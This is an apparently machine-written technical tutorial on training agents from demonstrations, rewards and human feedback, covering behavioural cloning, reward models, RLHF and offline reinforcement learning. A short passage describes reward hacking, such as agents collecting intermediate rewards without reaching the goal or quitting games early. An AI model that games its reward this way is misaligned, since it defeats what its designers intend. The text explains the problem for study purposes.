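# Demonstrations, rewards and human preferences: when each helps in training an agent from recorded data

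## Demonstrations, rewards and human feedback as training signals

In machine learning, an agent is a program that acts repeatedly in an environment, where each action changes what it meets next. Examples are a robot driving through a building and a language model writing an answer word by word. Nobody can write down the right action for every situation in advance, so engineers train the agent using some signal of what good behaviour is. People can show the agent what to do, and it copies their demonstrations. A designer can assign a number, the reward, to what happens, and training then searches for behaviour that collects more of it. Or people can judge behaviour, by picking the better of two attempts (a preference) or by marking a single attempt (a rating). Preferences and ratings are together called feedback.

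Engineers often have a fixed set of recordings and can pay for only a limited number of hours of human work. How they should use those hours depends on what information each training signal contains and what it leaves out.

### One drive, recorded four ways

A delivery robot might carry a parcel across an open hall, through a narrow door and up to a desk. It sends a steering command to its wheels ten times a second, so a drive of about a minute involves some 600 decisions. Almost any command will do in the hall, but an error of a few centimetres matters at the door.

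Suppose an operator steers the robot to the desk with a joystick. The resulting log of 600 pairs, each a camera picture and a joystick command, is a demonstration. The reward for the same drive can be a single number at the end, 1 if the parcel reached the desk and 0 if it did not. A designer could also give a small reward for every metre driven, which guides the robot more often but leaves more room for design mistakes. For a preference, a person watches two ten-second clips of the robot going through the door and picks the better one. For a rating, the person watches one clip and scores it, say, 7 out of 10. Stanford CS 224R's *Conservative Offline RL and Reward Learning*, a set of lecture slides from 2025, phrases the last two as questions to the rater: "Which trajectory is better?" and "How good is this trajectory?"

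### Policy, return and coverage

Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that picks its next action from what it observes. The policy, today usually a neural network, outputs a probability π(a | s) for each action a in situation s, called the state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task. The horizon, H, is the number of decisions in a trajectory, which is about 600 for the robot.

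Behavioural cloning treats the demonstrations as a book of worked answers. It adjusts the network until the demonstrated actions become probable, by minimising

$$L_{\text{BC}}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log \pi(a\mid s),$$

where D is the set of N recorded pairs. If the network gives the operator's actual command a probability of 0.9, that pair adds about 0.1 to the sum. At 0.5 it adds 0.7, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. Nothing in the formula refers to the parcel. A pair from the middle of the hall weighs as much as a pair from the doorway, although the first hardly affects the delivery and the second may decide it.

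Reinforcement learning starts from the other end. The sum of the rewards in one attempt is its return, and the goal is a policy with the highest expected return. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form, which without discounting comes to

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

an average over the trajectories τ that the policy π itself produces. (Discounting multiplies later rewards by a factor that shrinks with time, so that a reward now counts for more than the same reward later.) With the delivered-or-not reward, J is simply the share of drives that end at the desk. Now the operator has dropped out of the formula, and any way of getting there counts the same.

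A reward that arrives only at the end gives little help in choosing the 300th steering command. The value of an action, Q(s, a), helps with this because it is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Suppose the robot is a metre from the door and slightly too far left. If going straight on leads to a delivery 30% of the time and easing right does so 90% of the time, the Q-values are 0.3 and 0.9, so a better policy eases right. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sorts methods by what they learn. Some adjust the policy directly, some learn values and derive the policy from them, and actor-critic methods alternate between the two.

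A fixed dataset means estimating those Q-values from drives that have already happened. If no recorded drive eased right at that spot, the data contain no direct evidence for the 0.9. Coverage is how far the dataset contains the situations and actions that a good policy would meet and take. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, distinguishes a strong and a weak version. All-policy coverage, the strong version, requires every situation and action that any policy could reach. That is a lot to require. In Go, Che points out, almost everything is reachable under some policy. Single-policy coverage requires only what one particular policy would meet, and theorists measure it with a coefficient, C*, that rises as those situations get rarer in the data. A thousand drives by careful operators cover one decent route through the door well but contain almost nothing about what to do after bumping the frame.

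### From preferences to a reward

A preference is not a number that an agent can add up. Most methods therefore fit a reward model first, a network that assigns a reward to each step so that the clips people preferred come out with the higher totals. The usual link between totals and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write R(A) for the summed reward of clip A. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

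$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(R(A)-R(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}},$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal totals give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who brought the model to large neural networks, compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often the stronger one wins.

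Fitting the reward model works much like behavioural cloning, with judgements in place of actions. For each labelled pair, the loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the model's total reward for A is one point higher than for B, the loss is 0.31 when the person picks A and 1.31 when they pick B. In the second case, fitting moves the two totals closer together.

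The formula uses only the difference between the two totals, so adding the same constant to both changes no prediction, and the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. The size of a point comes from how consistently people choose. A rater who picks A over B in 73 of 100 showings puts A one point ahead, whether the rater thinks A is slightly better or vastly better. Perfectly consistent answers would push the gap up without limit. To account for careless answers, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the rater responds at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95% and lowers the 88% above to 84%.

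The formula also assumes that a clip's value is the sum of the values of its steps, whatever their order. A scrape in the first second counts as much as a scrape in the ninth. One judgement on a ten-second clip has to cover a hundred steering commands, so the network can learn which ones mattered only from many clips that overlap in some ways and differ in others. In the 2017 experiments, about 700 comparisons still came close to training on the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. Contractors compared clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds over each comparison. Each task was run only once with human labels, and one of the researchers did the labelling for two of the tasks. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) uses the same formula for pairs of driving trajectories, where the annotator is asked to pick the ethically more appropriate one.

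Ratings are simpler to train on. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl et al., 2025) trains the reward model so that the rewards in a clip sum to its rating from 1 to 10, with squared error as the loss. However, the rater has to use the scale consistently from one clip to the next.

Much of the research on feedback uses no human raters, which affects how far its results can be trusted. Metz and colleagues simulated all of their feedback with a program that computed each clip's true return, then sorted the returns into ten bins to produce ratings and compared them to produce preferences. In the cleanest version, such a rater never tires or changes its standard, and it has access to quantities that no person could see on a video. Christiano and colleagues tested both human and simulated raters. On all but one of the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient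 as simulated ones to equally efficient. The exception was Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, where people did clearly better than the program, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

### Writing text as a sequence of decisions

Language models fit the same scheme, as Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The action is the next token. The policy is the language model itself, which outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer of 300 tokens has a horizon of 300.

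For a language model, a human-written answer is a demonstration, and behavioural cloning on such answers is called supervised fine-tuning. It uses the same loss as for the robot. A preference is a choice between two answers to the same prompt. An important difference from driving is that the model's choice of token fully determines the next state, which is the old text with that token added, whereas the same steering command can leave a robot in slightly different places depending on the floor. A language model can also try new actions quickly and without risking a collision, for example by writing a thousand new answers overnight.

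### The three-stage pipeline

The method that made preferences a standard part of language-model training dates from 2022, when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A team of about 40 contractors provided all the human training signal.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning. The contractors wrote the kind of answers they wanted to see, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them on about 13,000 prompts.

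The second stage was training the reward model. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the language model's answers. Each ranking yields many preferences, since ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, but comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted after one pass, so they switched to processing each ranking as a unit. They used the Bradley-Terry loss. The resulting model predicted the choices of the contractors who had supplied its training data 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time. Both figures are close to the 73% rate at which any two contractors agreed with each other.

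In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the language model wrote new answers to about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored each one. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) then adjusted the policy to score higher. No person judged the answers during this stage. Ouyang and colleagues treated a whole answer as a single move with a single reward at the end. This is valid because the next state after each token is certain and there is no reward before the end.

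Left alone, the third stage tends to go wrong. The reward model has learned from a limited set of answers, and outside that range its scores are guesswork, so a policy that hunts for high scores will sooner or later find text that scores well for bad reasons. The standard remedy is a penalty on distance from the starting point. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\Big],$$

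where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score and π_SFT the policy at the end of the first stage. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price. Take β = 0.1 for illustration. An answer that has become 150 times likelier than it was under the starting policy has a log ratio of about 5 and costs half a point of reward. In Bradley-Terry terms half a point is the gap between a coin toss and a 62% preference. So the policy can still change a lot, provided that the reward model sees a real gain in it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already used the penalty for the same purpose. It offers no protection against a reward model that is wrong about ordinary answers, close to where the policy started.

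People preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to those of the model given only supervised fine-tuning about 73% of the time. These models are old, but the order of InstructGPT's training stages has lasted, and Stanford CS 224R taught the same sequence in 2025. The sequence can be adapted fairly easily to the delivery robot. The robot first learns to copy the operators' drives, and people then compare clips of its own driving. Finally, it practises against a reward learned from those comparisons, with a penalty that keeps it near the operators' style.

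### The signal and the data are separate choices

Choosing a training signal, such as preferences, is separate from choosing whether to train offline, using only recorded behaviour, or to gather new behaviour during training. Levine and colleagues describe three arrangements for collecting data. In online reinforcement learning, the latest policy acts and its own experience updates it. In the classic off-policy arrangement, each new policy adds its experience to a store that keeps the experience of all earlier policies. Offline reinforcement learning uses a dataset collected once, with nothing added during training, and the policy first acts in the world after training ends. The term "off-policy" can mislead newcomers, since most off-policy methods still collect new data.

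Each signal can go with either choice:

| Signal | Recorded behaviour only | Fresh behaviour during training |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | An expert supplies the right action for states that the learner itself has reached |
| Rewards | Offline reinforcement learning | Ordinary online reinforcement learning |
| Feedback | A reward model, or the policy itself, fitted to stored judgements | People judge the newest attempts while training continues |

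The basic form of direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model, belongs in the bottom left cell. InstructGPT doesn't fit neatly into one cell of the bottom row. Most of its comparisons were between answers from the supervised models, so the judgements were largely a fixed dataset, but the answers in the third stage were new.

Mixing up the two questions leads people to misread experiments. The 73% figure for InstructGPT shows that the added training as a whole helped, but not how much of the gain came from the kind of signal. The winning model had demonstrations as well as human judgements on 33,000 prompts and long practice on its own fresh answers, so the figure alone can't establish that preferences are a better signal than demonstrations.

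### What each signal leaves open

Demonstrations don't show which details of the behaviour matter. If an operator steered a robot along the left side of a hall, the floor on the right may have been wet, the joystick may pull to one side, or the operator may have kept left out of habit. The log is identical in all three cases, and a policy that copies it will always keep left. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) add in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is generally impossible to recover a person's goal reliably from demonstrations, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For example, an operator may drive quickly through a door but want the robot to slow down there when it drives itself.

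We can still sometimes learn more about the reward from a demonstration than from a comparison of two paths. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every human signal as a choice from a set of options, where the chance of picking an option rises exponentially with its reward. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. For a demonstration, the options are all the paths the person could have taken. In the paper's example, a small grid has a rug between the start and the goal. A demonstrated path around the rug rules out every reward under which walking on the rug is good. It also rules out those under which reaching the goal is bad, since many of the rejected paths never got there. A comparison between two paths that both end at the goal rules out only the first group. But nobody observes the set of options behind a demonstration, so we may wrongly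 infer that an operator rejected reversing when she never considered it.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than demonstrations do, because a demonstration shows only that one path is better than others from the same starting point, while people can compare any two paths. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result from Jeon and colleagues, who set one demonstration against one comparison. The proof concerns comparisons over the entire space of trajectories, far more than anyone has time to label.

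The problem with rewards is that an agent can score highly without doing what its designers want. The delivered-or-not reward gives a full score to a drive that scrapes the door frame and makes a visitor jump aside. The per-metre reward is worse, since a robot can earn it by circling in the hall. Kaufmann and colleagues cite real cases of agents that accumulated intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and of agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Researchers call this reward hacking. A person watching clips would quickly notice most of it, which is a large part of the argument for human feedback.

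But raters can only judge what they see. The standard simulated robotics tasks penalise large motor forces, and Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty from their experiments because forces do not show on a video. A preference also doesn't show the agent how to do the task. It only ranks two attempts, which may both be poor, so the agent needs another way to find better ones. In the same experiments, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took under an hour of the researchers' time. Such a robot is very hard for a person to steer, but the people only had to recognise which clip looked more like a flip. The robot had to produce the clips by trial and error, and the delivery robot would hit the door frame many times if it learned this way.

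## Copying demonstrations and where it stops working

Behavioural cloning avoids that kind of trial and error, since the delivery robot does not move until training is over. Building the clone first makes sense because it may be good enough, and because any method that takes more work has to outperform it. Without the clone, an engineer can't tell later how much of the final result came from the demonstrations alone.

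### How a small mistake grows

Supervised learning normally assumes that the test cases come from the same source as the training cases. A cloned policy breaks this assumption as soon as it acts, because its actions affect what it observes next. If the robot approaches the door two centimetres further left than any operator did, the camera picture differs slightly from every picture in the log. The network then has to extrapolate, so its command is more likely to be wrong than usual. A wrong command may put the robot five centimetres off, where the log is even less useful, a problem researchers call compounding error.

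If a policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake on each step, independently of the other steps, it completes 100 steps without a mistake with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over the robot's 600 steps, that probability drops to 0.24%. For nine drives in ten to be free of mistakes, the policy could make only about one mistake in 5,700 steps.

Many mistakes are harmless, such as a wobble in the middle of the hall. The classical analysis takes the worst case, in which one mistake ruins everything that follows. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give the argument in a few lines. If ε is the chance of a mistake at each step, the first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and the run then loses the remaining H − t + 1 steps. The expected loss is

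$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)\;\le\;\min\{H,\ \varepsilon H^2\}.$$

With one mistake in 10,000 steps, this comes to a loss of about half a step when H is 100 and about two steps when H is 200. Doubling the horizon quadruples the loss because there are twice as many chances to go wrong and, on average, twice as many steps left to lose. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the bound in 2010. It became the usual argument against copying and for methods where an expert corrects the learner's own attempts.

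### Where the square of the horizon comes from

Rajaraman and colleagues studied how well any method can learn from demonstrations in tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, and a reward of at most 1 per step. They proved that after N demonstrations no method can guarantee a gap between the expert's expected return and the learner's that is smaller than the order of |S|H²/N, even if it can consult the expert during N runs of its own. Behavioural cloning achieves that order when the expert is deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state at the same step. In this setting, no other method can improve on the order of its worst-case gap.

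The difficulty lies in states that the demonstrations never reach, where the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where any action leads. If the learner does know exactly how actions change the state, as it would with an accurate simulator, a different algorithm by the same researchers reduces H² to H^1.5.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, traced the square to a feature of this setting that most practical systems lack. The policies in it can follow a separate rule at every step, so a longer task contains more rules to learn. A neural network normally uses the same weights at step 300 as at step 299. Let Π be the set of policies the network can represent, n the number of demonstrations, and R the largest possible total reward. For a deterministic demonstrator who belongs to Π, Foster and colleagues proved that, with probability at least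 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi^{\star})-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where π* is the demonstrator and π̂ the clone trained with the logarithmic loss from the previous section. Nobody would budget demonstrations with this formula. Counting every setting of a million 32-bit weights already makes log |Π| about 22 million. What matters is that H does not appear. With a delivered-or-not reward, R is 1 and the bound is the same for a drive of 60 steps and one of 600. With a reward of up to 1 at every step, R equals H and the bound grows in proportion to the horizon, without the square.

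The proof counts faulty runs, whereas earlier proofs counted faulty steps. If the clone and the demonstrator start in the same place, they follow the same trajectory until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point in a run is the same whichever of them is driving. We can therefore estimate it from recorded demonstrations by checking what the clone would have done, with no correction for unfamiliar states. A run with any disagreement loses at most R in reward, so if 5% of runs contain one, the delivery rate falls by at most five percentage points.

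This is compatible with the 37% calculation, which held the error rate fixed. When the same rule applies at every step, a longer demonstration also contains more examples of that rule, and the theorem implies that the share of faulty runs need not grow with the horizon.

The demonstrator also has to be consistent. If the operator sometimes passes a pillar on the left and sometimes on the right, the bound on the gap in total reward shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations. With step-by-step rewards, the number of demonstrations needed then grows with the square of the horizon again. The table shows how many times more demonstrations the bounds of Foster and colleagues require when the horizon doubles and the permitted gap stays the same.

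| Policy and demonstrator | One reward at the end | A reward at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rule for each step, deterministic demonstrator | 2 times | 4 times |
| Shared network, deterministic demonstrator | No more | 2 times |
| Shared network, varying demonstrator | No more | 4 times |

The assumption that the demonstrator belongs to Π is harder to check. An operator may wait because they hear footsteps behind the door, and a policy that sees only the camera picture cannot reproduce that decision. Suppose that, for reasons like this, the best available network gets 0.1% of steps wrong. If the mistakes are independent, about 45% of 600-step drives contain at least one, and more demonstrations of the same kind will not change that.

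Foster and colleagues tested the theory with simulated demonstrators. They trained one network by reinforcement learning to make a stick figure walk, and used an existing network that plays the Atari game BeamRider. They cloned each into a fresh network of the same design, so the clone could represent its demonstrator. As the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps, the gap between clone and demonstrator stayed roughly flat for the walker and shrank somewhat for the game. The gap did grow with the horizon in a third task, where a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. The researchers attributed this to the task itself, because longer sequences seemed to need a more complex network.

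Task length, the usual argument against copying, is therefore not by itself a reason to reject cloning when the demonstrators are consistent and the network is capable. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, even a method that consults the expert throughout training can't improve on the linear growth. Better reasons to reject cloning are that the demonstrator sees things the policy doesn't, that demonstrators vary, or that the actions are continuous.

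### Steering angles are harder to copy than words

A language model picks its next token from a finite list, so it can match the demonstrator exactly, but a steering angle is a real number. If the operator steered 3.00 degrees and the clone steers 3.02, they disagree, and by the count above the whole run is faulty. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that this problem is unavoidable. From n exact samples of a reasonably smooth curve, a learner can get to within about 1/n of the curve and still have no chance of matching it exactly. Every run then contains a disagreement, and the guarantee of Foster and colleagues gives no useful bound. The size of the errors and whether they grow matter instead.

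They can grow exponentially, even in systems that look safe. Simchowitz and colleagues consider stable systems, where the effect of any push dies away quickly, both when the expert is steering and when nobody is. For policies that are smooth, look only at the current state and add at most the same random noise everywhere, they construct tasks where the cost in deployment is at least of the order of

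$$\min\{1.05^{H}\,\epsilon_n,\ c\},$$

where ε_n is the achievable error on the expert's own trajectories and c is a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. Over 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 130.

The construction uses two systems in which a correction that shrinks a deviation in one enlarges it in the other. The expert never lets the deviation arise, so the recordings from the two systems look identical. Doing nothing would be safe, since both systems settle by themselves, but it wouldn't reproduce the recorded commands. Any smooth policy that does reproduce them amplifies small errors in at least one system, and the recordings don't identify which system the learner is in.

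If the system is unstable without the expert, like a pole balanced on a hand, the worst-case factor becomes 2^H, again up to a cap. This holds for every method that learns only from the expert's trajectories, however complex its policy. Adding rewards to the same recordings doesn't help, because the recordings still don't show what happens away from the expert's path.

These are worst cases, and the walking figure of Foster and colleagues is evidence that they are not typical, because it also had continuous actions and its gap did not grow with the horizon. Still, when Simchowitz and colleagues ran standard methods on their constructed stable system, the clone got worse in deployment during training even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell, and random commands did better than every learned policy.

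In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse two fairly simple remedies that robotics engineers already use. The first is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a short sequence of commands and carries it out before using the camera again. Within the sequence, the policy can't react to its own errors and so can't amplify them, and in a stable system the errors fade. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough sequences prevent errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable on its own. Robot arms often meet this condition, because the policy outputs a target position and a fast low-level controller tracks it. A wheeled robot pointing slightly left keeps going left, so chunking alone would not protect the delivery robot.

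The other remedy works in less stable systems, provided the expert can recover from small disturbances. The engineer adds small random disturbances to the commands during the demonstration, so the recordings show how the expert responds from slightly wrong positions. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, this did about as well as more elaborate methods that repeatedly query the expert. Someone with a finished dataset can still use chunking, but can't add the expert's reactions to disturbances afterwards. Logs in which operators drifted a little and corrected themselves may therefore be more useful than logs without such errors.

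### When many answers are right

Cloning has a different problem in language models. A mathematics question may have millions of correct solutions, counting every choice of wording and method. Cloning tries to reproduce the demonstrator's whole distribution over them, so the model has to learn one person's habits of phrasing along with the mathematics. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats an entire answer as a single action, so errors cannot compound. It drops the assumption that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small set, and assumes only that the rule for scoring answers is one of N known candidate reward functions. The learner never sees any scores and is not told which candidate is the true one.

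Under this assumption, Joshi and colleagues prove that maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations, as cloning does, can fail to learn. They give another algorithm that aims for a good answer without trying to match the demonstrator's distribution. It comes within ε of a perfect demonstrator after on the order of log N / ε demonstrations. When the demonstrator makes mistakes, the number needed can rise to the order of log N / ε².

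Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, show that this rise disappears if the learner may return two or more answers and only the best one counts. They still assume a known set of reward functions but place no condition on the demonstrator. In their example, a question has two possible answers, one of which is right, and the demonstrator gives the right one 52% of the time. A learner limited to one answer has to work out which is slightly more common in the demonstrations, whereas a learner allowed two can return both and be certain to include the right one.

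In general, with k answers the number of demonstrations falls to the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(\frac{\log N}{\log k}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big),$$

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For ε = 0.01, the change from 1/ε² to 1/ε is a change from 10,000 to 100, before the other factors. Going from 2 answers to 16 divides the log N term by four. That second saving can vanish if the learner has to do well under all N reward functions at once.

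The saving is only useful where something can pick out the best answer, such as a test suite for a computer program. Chakraborty and Ma do not settle how much of it would be lost with an unreliable checker. The delivery robot can't benefit from it, because it can't drive through the door twice and keep the better attempt.

The two-answer example suggests that collecting several demonstrations of the same question can be an inefficient way to find the better answer. If the demonstrator is right 52% of the time, it would take roughly 1,700 repeats before the majority was right with 95% probability. If the demonstrator is always right, one demonstration already gives an acceptable answer and repeats mostly show other ways to word it, so new questions are usually a better use of the demonstrator's time. Repeats are more useful for checking demonstrators' consistency, which the horizon bounds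 depend on.

### Copying only the best attempts

If the log records how each attempt turned out, the simplest way to use that reward is to delete the poor attempts and clone the rest, which is called filtered cloning. The training code stays the same, and the only new decision is how good an attempt must be to keep.

Suppose the log holds 1,000 drives. Half take a short cut that succeeds 30% of the time, and half take a safe route that succeeds 90% of the time. An agent cloned from all the drives would deliver 60% of its parcels. Keeping only the successful drives, which takes one line of code, leaves 150 short cuts and 450 safe drives. An agent cloned from those takes the short cut a quarter of the time and delivers 75%. A method that compared the values of the two routes would estimate 0.3 for the short cut and 0.9 for the safe route, so it would always take the safe route and deliver 90%.

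The difference arises because the filter removes all 350 failed short cuts, so the short cut looks perfectly safe in the remaining data. The filter also removes the good parts of bad drives, such as a clean pass through the door by a robot that then missed the desk. It keeps reckless drives that succeeded by luck along with the skilful ones.

The filter can also shift the mix of tasks. If the 30% and 90% had belonged to hard and easy starting points instead of routes, filtering would have cut the hard ones from half of the data to a quarter, giving the clone less practice where it needed more. Choosing the best attempts separately for each starting point avoids this if each has enough attempts to choose from. A stricter threshold leaves better but fewer examples, and keeping the top 5% of this log would leave only 50 drives. Filtered cloning is still the natural second baseline to try before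 offline reinforcement learning, whose measured results against cloning are mixed and have their own section.

### How to tell that copying has reached its limit

The most direct way to test whether more demonstrations would help is to train on a quarter of them, then half, then all, and measure each policy's success rate in actual runs. As a rough expectation based on the bounds of Foster and colleagues, each doubling of the data should cut the gap to the demonstrators by about half if they are consistent and by about 30% if they vary. Real curves will differ, but if the success rate levels off well below the demonstrators' own, more recordings of the same kind are unlikely to help. The network may be too limited, or the operators may be reacting to something the camera doesn't show.

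Error on held-out demonstrations is a poor substitute for running the policy, as the rising costs in Simchowitz and colleagues' experiment showed. It can also mislead in milder cases. Foster and colleagues found that held-out error tracked their walking figure's performance well when they trained with the logarithmic loss, but when they used squared error, policies with nearly the same held-out error earned quite different rewards.

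An engineer can also find the moment each failed run went wrong and search the log for the most similar situation. If most failures start in situations with no close match, the demonstrations cover too few situations. Fifty new demonstrations that start from those situations may then help more than 500 ordinary ones, as may having the expert correct the robot's own attempts. If the failures start in situations that do have close matches, the demonstrations there may conflict. When half the operators pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, a network trained with squared error can average the two and drive straight at the pillar. A policy that outputs a probability for each option avoids this failure.

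Finally, the demonstrators' skill may limit the clone. All the guarantees above compare the clone with the person it copies, however skilled that person is. A clone can do slightly better than its demonstrators by averaging out their random slips, but training doesn't optimize for this. Scoring the operators on the same starting points as the robot shows how much better copying could help. If the operators deliver 85% of parcels and the clone delivers 83%, perfect copying would add two percentage points.

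## When logged rewards beat copying

A log often contains better decisions than its average drive, so recorded rewards can help an agent succeed more often than the demonstrators did. Using only the log, offline reinforcement learning compares the values of the available actions at every step, as in the choice between the short cut and the safe route. It can also fail in ways that cloning can't, and published comparisons of the two methods have produced conflicting results.

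### Learning values from a log

The algorithm first cuts the recorded drives into transitions. A transition describes a single step: the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. Q-learning, the classic method, starts with arbitrary guesses for the Q-values and repeatedly moves each guess towards a target:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\; r+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The target is the reward for this step plus the discount factor γ times the value of the best action in the next state. Researchers call this temporal-difference (TD) learning because it corrects one estimate using another made one step later.

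With γ = 1 and a reward of 1 for a delivery, the last transition before the desk has a target of 1, because nothing follows it. Once the network has learned that value, the transition before it also gets a target of 1, and so on back towards the start. In a 600-step drive, the value of the delivery takes about 600 such corrections to reach the first steering command. Where the log contains several continuations from the same spot, the maximum selects the best one.

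### Why unrecorded actions look too good

That maximum covers every action the robot could take in s′, including actions no operator ever took there. The network estimates values for these too, but the log has no data to correct them. Suppose ten steering commands at some spot all have a true value of 0.5, and the network's estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimates are right on average, but the largest of the ten will be about 0.65 because taking the maximum picks out the most positive error. This inflated number then becomes part of the target for the previous step, where taking another maximum adds more error.

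In online training, the robot would try the overrated command, hit the door frame and learn a lower value for it. Offline training gives it no chance to try the command, so the error isn't corrected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this problem extrapolation error.

One remedy is pessimism, which means lowering the estimates that have little data behind them. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, analyse a version that subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of each action in each state. The penalty shrinks as the log contains more records of that action in that state. With an illustrative penalty of 1/√n, where n is the number of records, an action estimated at 0.9 from four records scores 0.4, and one estimated at 0.8 from 400 records scores 0.75. The policy therefore chooses the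 second.

Counting records doesn't work with camera pictures, since no picture occurs twice. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead trains the network to give lower values to actions that the log doesn't contain. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) points out that this can make the value estimates too low.

Another remedy is to keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) maximizes estimated value only over actions that resemble those in the log, and implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids evaluating unrecorded actions during training. If the recorded actions are good, staying close to them accounts for much of the policy's performance, and on some datasets training with a wrong reward produces as good a policy as training with the true one.

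How much correction a method needs depends on the data. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes experiments in which ordinary off-policy algorithms did better than methods designed for offline use when trained on deliberately varied, exploratory recordings. Such varied data leaves few actions whose value the network must estimate without examples.

### Joining the good parts of two failed drives

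Suppose the robot earns 1 for delivering a parcel and loses 1 for hitting the door frame. In one recorded drive, it passes the door cleanly but then turns the wrong way and never finds the desk, for a total of 0. In another, it hits the frame but delivers the parcel, for a total of 0 again. Neither is a good demonstration, and a filter that keeps only drives with a positive total would delete both.

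Q-learning works backwards from the delivery in the second drive and assigns a value of 1 to the spot just inside the door. The first drive reached the same spot without scraping the frame, so its steering through the doorway is worth 1. Scraping the frame is worth −1 + 1 = 0. The learned policy therefore goes through the door as in the first drive and continues to the desk as in the second, for a total of 1, which neither drive achieved.

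This is called stitching. It requires that the two drives pass through the same state, or through states that the network treats as the same, and that the log contain the reward somewhere. If neither drive had reached the desk, the algorithm would have had no delivery to work backwards from.

On D4RL, a standard set of offline benchmarks, filtered cloning and similar methods do about as well as full offline reinforcement learning on walking and running tasks, but most of them fail on maze tasks. *Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?* (Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) explains the difference by the need for stitching. The walking data come from the training history of other reinforcement learning agents and include complete, good runs, so finding and copying those is enough. The mazes require stitching together pieces of different runs. Cloning can still do well in a maze if the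 policy receives the goal as an extra input, but someone has to know that the goal is the right input to add.

A compromise that takes less computation is to estimate the values of the recorded behaviour once and use them to improve the clone once. This can combine the wrong parts of the recordings. Suppose nine out of ten recorded drives get lost after the door, and leaving the parcel at reception always earns 0.3. If the robot continues as the operators did, going through the door is worth only 0.1, so a single improvement sends it to reception. Full Q-learning also corrects what happens after the door, so the value of going through rises towards 1 and the robot goes to the desk.

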